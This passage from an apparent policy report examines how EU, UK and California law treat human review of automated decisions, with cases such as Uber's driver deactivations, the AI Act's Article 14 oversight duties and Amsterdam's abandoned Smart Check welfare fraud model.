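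On this reasoning, Poland's job-seeker profiles would probably have counted as automated decisions, since clerks almost never changed them. Poland would then have needed a law with adequate safeguards, but its law gave the unemployed no way to contest a profile.

A drawback of the test is that the result does not depend on whether the score is accurate. If a lender's score were excellent, careful staff would also refuse nearly everyone who scored low. To get outside Article 22, they would have to give other considerations more weight, which could make their decisions worse, as it did for the weaker bail judges. The lender would do better to admit that its decisions are automated, rely on one of the exceptions and offer a proper review to applicants who ask for one.

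The ruling also affects companies that buy their software. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, argues that a company cannot transfer its Article 22 duty to a supplier by contract, because the duty belongs to whoever makes the decision about the person. After SCHUFA, the supplier can also count as making that decision. The Court of Justice strengthened the position of people with poor scores in February 2025, when it held that an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her score.

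### Uber's drivers

In October 2020, a British drivers' union filed a challenge against Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. The case put the quality of human review before a court. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that some drivers had lost their accounts after Uber's systems detected irregular trips that the company associated with fraud.

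In February 2021, the district court treated the dismissals as automated and ordered Uber to take the drivers back, in a case the company had not contested. In March, Uber did contest a case. The court accepted its account that specialist staff had reviewed the evidence, and it found no solely automated decision.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with the drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the judges rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence because they found the reviews to be only symbolic. They also did not let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. Uber still did not give a satisfactory explanation. That October a court ordered it to pay the dismissed drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business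 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR fine so far according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this.

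Uber has appealed. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, noting that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*. That figure covers one year and leaves out drivers Uber temporarily suspended for suspected fraud. Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that the company also says people now take part in these decisions.

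The fine gives companies less guidance on rubber-stamping than its size suggests, because the authority did not have to decide how good a review must be. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". A company that wants to avoid such a fine will add a person to the process. Whether that person does anything useful will depend on regulators and judges looking as closely as the appeal court did in 2023.

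The authority's treatment of temporary blocks could matter well beyond Uber. A blocked driver earns nothing through the app until somebody lifts the block, so human review after the block comes too late to prevent the loss, as it did for the Dutch parents waiting for childcare benefit. If a temporary loss of income is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, later human review does not take the original decision outside it.

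### Changes in Brussels and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, and clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a lender that could easily employ loan officers may struggle to argue that automation is necessary. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

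The national governments seem to have had doubts too. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on the package on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament will start only once it has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 stays in force until the Council and Parliament agree on a new text.

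The United Kingdom has written the regulators' idea of meaningful review into statute. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 22A*). Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

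That closes the loophole on paper, but the Act also weakens the rule itself. British organisations may now make most solely automated decisions as long as they inform the person and offer a chance to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. With fewer restrictions to avoid, a company has less to gain from a nominal reviewer. For most solely automated decisions, Britain now relies on people to request a review, which many never do.

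### California's SB 947

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, concerns employers. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that an Amazon lawyer wrote in 2018 that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over warehouse workers' productivity. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system, but under SB 947 having the power to override will not be enough.

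The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the output. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

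However, the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner was idle for two hours. A reviewer could confirm the result from the scanner log without talking to her supervisor, who might have explained that the conveyor belt had broken down. The law lists witness interviews and managers' evaluations as possible evidence but requires neither. In June 2026 the bill would still have required "an independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

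The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers also removed workers' right to sue for damages, changed "worker" to "employee", and dropped "deactivation" from the main provisions. California generally treats app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the law probably will not protect workers like the Uber drivers who won in Amsterdam.

The penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a manager paid $50 an hour needs two hours for a thorough investigation and five minutes to glance at the scanner log. If only the penalty counts, skipping the $100 investigation saves the employer money unless it expects the authorities to catch at least one violation in five. But the five-minute check costs about $4 and may well satisfy the law, so the employer doesn't have to take that risk. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which makes ignoring the law riskier but doesn't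 make a cursory check less attractive.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A–22D | California: SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | The same | Discipline and dismissal of employees |
| Solely automated decisions | Banned, with three exceptions | Mostly allowed with safeguards; stricter limits for sensitive data | Banned |
| What the reviewer must do | Have a real influence on the result | Be meaningfully involved | Corroborate the output, possibly from the same data |
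| What the affected person can do | Ask for human intervention and contest the decision, if it rests on a contract or consent | Ask for human intervention and contest the decision | Request a description of the data used and contact a named person, but not sue |

### Purposes other than accuracy

Reviewers often make an accurate algorithm's decisions worse, so the best defence of these rules does not depend on accuracy. In 2023 the American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price listed nine roles that a person in an automated process can play, one of which is correcting errors. The person may also protect the dignity of those affected, bear responsibility, slow the process, take over when the system fails or give the public someone to talk to. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should state which role they intend and equip the person for it.

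Commentators most often justify Article 22 on grounds of dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes the rule as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On this view, Uber wronged a driver whom its software cut off overnight for suspected fraud, even if the suspicion was correct, because nobody had considered what she might say. Having a human approve the decision without examining it does nothing for her dignity. It may even make matters worse, because the notice that SB 947 requires will tell a dismissed employee that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, whether the review took two hours or ten seconds.

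Reuben Binns, a British scholar of data protection and computing, bases his defence on individual justice, the idea that each case deserves a decision on its own merits. A statistical model treats a person as one of a group with similar features. He argues that only human judgment can take into account relevant facts about a person's situation that the designers did not foresee. The Dutch parent with the missing signature needed someone to exercise that judgment.

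Officials also generalise, sometimes on worse grounds than a model does. The Dutch grants officials looked closely at a girl's individual circumstances and gave her less money because she could sew. Binns acknowledges that individual justice can also conflict with treating like cases alike. A reviewer who only approves outputs contributes nothing to individual justice. Binns's argument is therefore strongest where the law gives the reviewer a reason to depart from the general rule, such as a hardship clause, and an appeal court can check how the reviewer used it.

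Even a careless reviewer slows the process down. At 30 seconds a case, 10,000 approvals take about 83 hours, which limits how quickly an agency can act on a bad idea. Australia could pursue far more people for supposed debts once it removed compliance officers from most cases. The limit is weak, though, because an agency can hire more reviewers or give them less time per case.

| Purpose | Could a rubber stamp serve it? |
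|---|---|
| Correcting errors | No |
| Dignity | No, and it can mislead the person affected |
| Individual justice | No |
| Taking over when the system fails | Only if the failure is obvious, such as a sudden tenfold rise in refusals |
| Slowing the process down | Yes, a little |
| Someone for the public to contact | Partly, but the contact may be unable to explain or change the decision |
| Accountability | It supplies a name, but possibly of someone with little control |
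| Making the decision seem legitimate | Yes, until somebody investigates |

Companies can be held accountable for inadequate human review, even when a reviewer made the mistake. The Dutch authority fined Uber rather than an employee who had failed to check an alert, and the appeal court treated symbolic reviews as a reason to rule against the company. Where regulators enforce Article 22 this way, a nominal reviewer does little to shield the company from liability.

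The rule's clearest benefits have also come from enforcement rather than from reviewers catching mistakes. It gave Uber's drivers a legal basis for demanding explanations and contesting dismissals, and it gave people with poor credit scores a way to counter the claim that somebody else had made the decision. These benefits would remain even if reviewers were found never to improve accuracy. But they came slowly. The French drivers first complained in 2020 about incidents going back to 2018, and the resulting 2026 fine is still under appeal.

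## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: a duty to make oversight effective

If a system is high-risk under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the company that makes it must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The organisation that uses it must then appoint people who are able to do so. Giving a person real influence over the result does not remove these duties, though it does free an organisation from the limits on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

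A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the annex's eight areas, which include employment, essential public services, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Systems that score benefit claims, rank job applicants or search police footage for a face would normally fall within these areas.

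### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, and to give it a suitable interface.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from intended use or from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. Accepting every score without opening the file is arguably foreseeable misuse, since researchers have observed officials doing it so often. Under this paragraph, oversight matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

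Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them in, for example by making the software withhold a refusal until someone has opened the file. It can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a second check of every refusal.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

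- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These powers go beyond correcting individual cases. Hotline staff in Allegheny County made up for many wrong scores one family at a time, without fixing the fault that caused them. Someone who monitors the whole system and can halt it may be able to protect everyone it affects. An agency that halts a benefits system also needs another way to pay people, or stopping it will also cause harm.

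A provider complies with paragraph 4 by making these things possible. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output.

### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 sets a specific rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

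Requiring two confirmations affects right matches as well as wrong ones. If each checker rejects a share *d* of the wrong matches and a share *f* of the right ones, and they make their mistakes independently, the pair rejects

*1 − (1 − d)²* of the wrong matches and *1 − (1 − f)²* of the right ones.

If one checker stops 60% of wrong matches (*d*) and discards 10% of right ones (*f*), two checkers stop 84% of the wrong matches but also discard 19% of the right ones.

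Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit gives reason to doubt that the two checks are independent, because the resemblance that misled the software can also mislead both checkers. The requirement to check "separately" should at least stop the second checker from copying the first, but the Act does not require them to use different evidence.

EU or national law can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check on the ground that the check is disproportionate. Mistakes by these authorities can deprive people of their liberty.

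The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out further limits on police who search recorded footage. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match. They usually need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, but not for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. The search that led to Williams was arguably of that kind, so police in an EU country with an exemption might be able to run a similar one without approval or a second checker. They still couldn't rely solely on the match, but the Detroit police also had a line-up, which added almost nothing, and it's unclear whether that would be enough to satisfy the rule.

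### What a welfare agency would have to do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

Suppose a city's welfare agency buys software that scores applications for housing benefit. It sends each low-scoring application to an official with a recommendation to refuse. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Commission treats AI as high-risk where it materially influences access to services such as benefits, so this software would qualify. The main duties would divide as follows:

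| Matter | The vendor (provider) | The agency (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the software | Tests it and explains, for instance, that it often misjudges self-employed applicants | Follows the instructions and trains officials on such cases |
| Automation bias | Supplies the software in a form that helps officials stay aware of it | Appoints officials with the training and support to question a score |
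| Disagreement | Builds in a way to override the recommendation | Gives officials the authority to use it |
| Faults | Builds in a safe way to halt the software | Monitors it, suspends it if it may endanger people's rights, and tells the vendor and the authorities |
| Data | Trains and tests the software on data of suitable quality | Makes sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
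| Records | Makes the software keep logs | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| Openness | Declares that the software meets the Act's requirements and registers it | Registers its own use and tells applicants about the software |

Suppose a self-employed applicant gets a low score because her income varies. An official who knows about this weakness in the system could call her and ask for her accounts. But if the agency expects the official to clear 80 applications in an eight-hour day, the official has six minutes for each, and the call might take ten. The vendor has met its obligations, but whether the agency has met its own depends on what "necessary support" means.

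The six-month minimum for logs is also short, since an appeal or an audit of whether refusals were right can take longer. The agency has to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which for benefit decisions should probably be several years.

Some agencies would have the duties of both provider and deployer. The Dutch benefits office, for example, trained its own risk model, so it would have held both roles under the Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation also becomes a provider if it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. If officials asked an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, their agency could therefore take on design duties that it has no practical means of carrying out.

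### The delay and the missing standard

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that start to 2 December 2027, and the start for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

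Public authorities have even longer, until 2 August 2030, if a system of the same type and model was lawfully on the EU market or in service before December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly. The agency in the example could buy its software in 2028 and wait two more years, provided that the vendor had sold an identical copy before the December 2027 deadline. A private company using such a system never has to comply unless the design changes significantly.

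The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26's requirement for trained reviewers is stricter, but it will not apply before the end of 2027.

A technical standard could settle much of what "effectively" means. If a system follows a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal), the Act presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since produced one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others.

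The standard on human oversight is now a public draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards institute, published it in August and took comments until 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it contains requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. That emphasis suits the design duties in Article 14, but the standard is less likely to settle how many cases a welfare official should have to review in a day.

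### Human involvement and the Article 6(3) exemption

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, more than three months after its deadline. The Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report), because adding a person doesn't change the system's purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a provider can't also use it to avoid that classification.

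The consultation closed on 23 June, and the Commission appears not to have published a final version by October. If it keeps this position, adding an approval button will not help a vendor at the classification stage. The July regulation also requires guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could address reviewers' working conditions.

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still escape the high-risk class through Article 6(3). This exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence decisions. To qualify, the provider must intend the system to do one of four things:

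- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in people's earlier decisions, or departures from those patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessments unless a person properly reviews them;
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. In its draft, software that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews is exempt, but software that ranks candidates is high-risk. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications can be exempt, but not if it works out the qualifications itself.

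The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate their finances, reliability or other characteristics. The housing benefit software does this, so it would be high-risk no matter how many officials looked at its results.

For systems that don't profile anyone, the reviewer's role can still affect the classification by helping to show that the system does only preparatory work. A program's summary of an applicant's letter may determine the outcome, despite looking like preparatory work, if it leaves out a disability and the official never opens the letter. The provider makes the first judgment about whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons, give them to the authorities on request and register the system, although the July regulation shortened the registration form.

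Some harmful systems are too simple for the Act to cover, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly fall outside that definition, and the Polish job-seeker profiles, which added up points for each answer, might too.

### Can anyone enforce "effective"?

Article 14 does not define how effective oversight has to be. The Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu warned in 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act, that lawmakers like human oversight because it is easy to introduce and observe. She feared that it could become an empty procedure used to justify automation. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier pointed out in a 2025 article that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but contains no test of whether a reviewer is aware enough. Even sufficient awareness may not reduce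 the bias.

The evidence supports that last doubt. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one despite a warning. Over-reliance is also hard to prove in a single case. An official who wrongly refuses an applicant with a low score may have trusted the score too much or made the same mistake without it. Comparing officials who saw scores with officials who didn't could reveal over-reliance across hundreds of cases, but an applicant who appeals has only her own case.

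Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. It mentions automation bias in the provider's duties (Article 14) but not in the deployer's (Article 26), although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as the caseload. If officials approve wrong refusals, the vendor can blame the agency for allowing six minutes per application, and the agency can reply that it followed the vendor's instructions.

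The vendor could prevent this by specifying ten minutes per application in those instructions, which Article 26 would oblige the agency to follow. But it has a commercial reason not to. Reviewing 60,000 applications a year would take 10,000 hours at ten minutes each, but 1,000 hours at one minute each. An agency that wants to save money will prefer the vendor that asks for one minute.

Defenders of Article 14 reply that "effectively" requires much more than a person's presence. Baum and Laux (2026) make this argument in detail in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, so Laux has contributed to both sides of the dispute. A person can be a necessary step in a process, as when no refusal goes out until an official clicks "approve", or can stand outside a process that would run without them, able to correct or stop it. Human oversight, in their view, means the second role, and the person must also be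 prepared for it and able to reduce the risks substantially.

On this reading, an agency could break Article 14 if an official approved every refusal without looking at the files. It could also comply without anyone approving each decision, if trained staff monitored the software and stepped in when necessary. The GDPR might still forbid that arrangement, since its Article 22 applies separately. Baum and Laux therefore think Article 14 can protect people better than a formal human role under Article 22. That is true of Article 22's wording alone, but the difference is smaller in practice because the Amsterdam appeal court had already refused to count Uber's symbolic reviews as human involvement.

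Baum and Laux admit that it is hard to say how much risk reduction is enough, since there is no objective standard for "safe enough". A regulator who followed their reading would know what to measure but not what result to require.

They also see a conflict when the same official approves decisions and oversees the system. Someone who has approved 500 refusals is badly placed to notice that the software refuses too many people. They suggest having other staff look for patterns across all the decisions and separate staff check legal compliance. Looking for patterns could have exposed the bias in the American hiring experiment.

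### Oversight alongside the other duties

Another defence is that the Act does not rely on the reviewer alone. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements in Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A vendor whose software is wrong half the time therefore can't comply just by telling officials to watch it carefully. This answers part of Green's complaint that policymakers use reviewers to excuse flawed systems.

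The answer is incomplete because most vendors judge their own compliance. For Annex III systems, outside assessment bodies have a role only in biometrics. The vendor of the housing benefit software would declare that the software was accurate enough and that officials could oversee it effectively, and national authorities could check afterwards.

The duties can also conflict, because as the vendor makes the software more accurate, review becomes more likely to add more errors than it removes. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the risk, so the agency can sensibly send officials only the recommended refusals, much as DWP does with flagged requests.

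Oversight also depends on what the vendor knows. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with an Italian bank, studied recruitment systems that rely on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the vendor may not get enough technical information to show that the whole system complies, and that the deployer may then struggle to oversee it. The July regulation should help a little, because it requires the vendor and the model's supplier to agree in writing on information and technical access, and lets authorities fine those who break this rule.

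### What would show compliance

Companies often offer an organisational chart as proof that they meet Article 26, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has time to do it or ever finds a mistake. Better evidence exists for each of the duties:

| Duty | Easy to produce | More convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | A manual | Officials can pick out the kinds of application that the software often misjudges |
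| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | Officials keep catching planted errors after months of use |
| Interpret the output | An explanation beside each score | Officials can say roughly how many of 100 people with a given score qualify |
| Override the output | An override button | Records show that officials use it, are usually right and suffer no penalty |
| Halt the system | A stop button | A drill in which staff halt the software and still pay applicants on time |
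| Have competence, authority and support | An organisational chart | Records of time per case, test results and access to other evidence |

A test with planted errors could also help settle who is responsible when review fails. Before selling the software, the vendor would give trained officials realistic applications, some with wrong recommendations. It would then publish the share of errors they caught, the share of correct recommendations they wrongly changed, and how much time they had.

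Suppose officials in the vendor's test caught 60% of the errors when given ten minutes per application. The agency later receives 10,000 recommendations to refuse, of which 1,000 are wrong, but gives its officials only two minutes each. It plants errors to test them and finds that they catch 20%. They therefore correct about 200 wrong refusals instead of 600, and the agency is probably responsible for most of that shortfall of 400. If the agency had allowed ten minutes and its officials still caught only 20%, the vendor's test or the agency's training would be the more likely cause. Results from other agencies using the same software would help to determine which.

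Article 14 doesn't expressly require such a test. The Commission could recommend one in its guidelines, and the standards bodies could include one in the final standard, with a minimum catch rate for each type of decision. Without published results, applicants will find it hard to challenge poor oversight. Article 86 will entitle many of them to an explanation of the system's role in their case, but that explanation need not include how many of the system's errors the agency's officials catch. Fines may not put much pressure on the agency either, because each member state decides how far they apply to its public authorities.

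## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: reviewing the system before it decides

Article 14 of the AI Act governs how people oversee a high-risk system after an agency has chosen to use it. Green wants the law to require what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify an algorithm with evidence and win public approval before using it. Amsterdam went through much of this process with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and then abandoned the model.

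### Green's two stages

The first stage is a written justification. Green proposes that the agency begin by checking for "red lines", uses that governments should ban no matter how accurate the algorithm is. His examples include facial recognition and predictive policing.

If the use is permissible, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision needs a lot of discretion when officials have to balance conflicting aims in cases that nobody can classify in advance. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it predicts accurately and fairly, if outsiders can inspect its code and training data, and if the agency can properly measure the outcome it predicts. Higher stakes call for stronger proof. Green combines the two considerations in a table:

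| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is less trustworthy** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm is more trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, alone or with light supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

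Dutch student grants belong on the left because they follow detailed rules about income, while criminal sentencing belongs on the right because it depends on what the offender deserves as well as on risk. Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that the combination works. Green suggests starting with lay people, who are cheap to recruit, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency may go ahead only if the results suggest that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that people can oversee it as expected. The agency also needs a plan to keep monitoring them afterwards, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

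In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green bases the local version on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to hold a public meeting and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they considered those comments, as they already do for new regulations. When Green wrote, he found no policy that required either the experiments or the public approval.

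### How Smart Check worked

Lighthouse Reports (a nonprofit newsroom), MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, with the city's cooperation. Their account is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and they can delay payments that people badly need.

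The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial selection. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers also tried to avoid facts such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to trace. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

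The training data had two weaknesses, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Over half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's official entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, describes three steps that staff carried out after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department, made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

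### Choosing a measure of fairness

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. To judge whether the model was fair, the city first had to choose what to measure, and Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much that choice matters:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who is worse off |
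|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But the figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Even if the city had cut the non-Dutch figure on its chosen measure to the Dutch level of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. Whether that is fair is a political question that a caseworker reviewing one file can't settle.

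In the first results, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

The developers then changed the weights of the training cases. Cases in which investigators had found a problem counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases without a problem, they did the reverse. This nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants but widened the gap between parents and people without children. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

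### A council of benefit recipients says no

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and people from interest groups. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council advised the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

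According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected that the model treated age as a risk factor and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. The developers removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, but continued the project. These changes responded to some of the council's objections but not to its main one, that the city shouldn't build the model at all.

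Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### The pilot

The city tested Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to August according to the city's research platform, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time, applicants the model flagged could face a real investigation.

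The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while their likelihood of finding something barely changed. The city's research platform says the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more wrongful ones. A comparison group would have helped, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot.

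"Inconclusive" may be the right description of the pilot's evidence on bias. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone (both figures are invented), a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated women and men alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The city would have needed about 7,000 applications, or one to two years at the pilot's pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted roughly 12 more months.

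In early November Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on its AI systems, recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, stopped it because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The council agreed with his decision the following April.

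### Which of Green's steps revealed the problem

| Green's step | What Amsterdam did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Check for uses that should be banned | Assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted the Participation Council | The council advised stopping, and the city continued |
| Establish that the algorithm is trustworthy | Disclosed the code and tested accuracy and bias on recent applications | The tests revealed bias against migrants, which the developers appeared to fix |
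| Show by experiment that people can oversee it | Wrote instructions and planned training on automation bias; the register describes no such experiment | No evidence either way |
| Win public approval before use | Informed the elected council shortly before the pilot | The council voted only after the executive had stopped the project |
| Monitor the system in use | Ran a limited pilot with stated goals | The pilot revealed new bias and no clear improvement |

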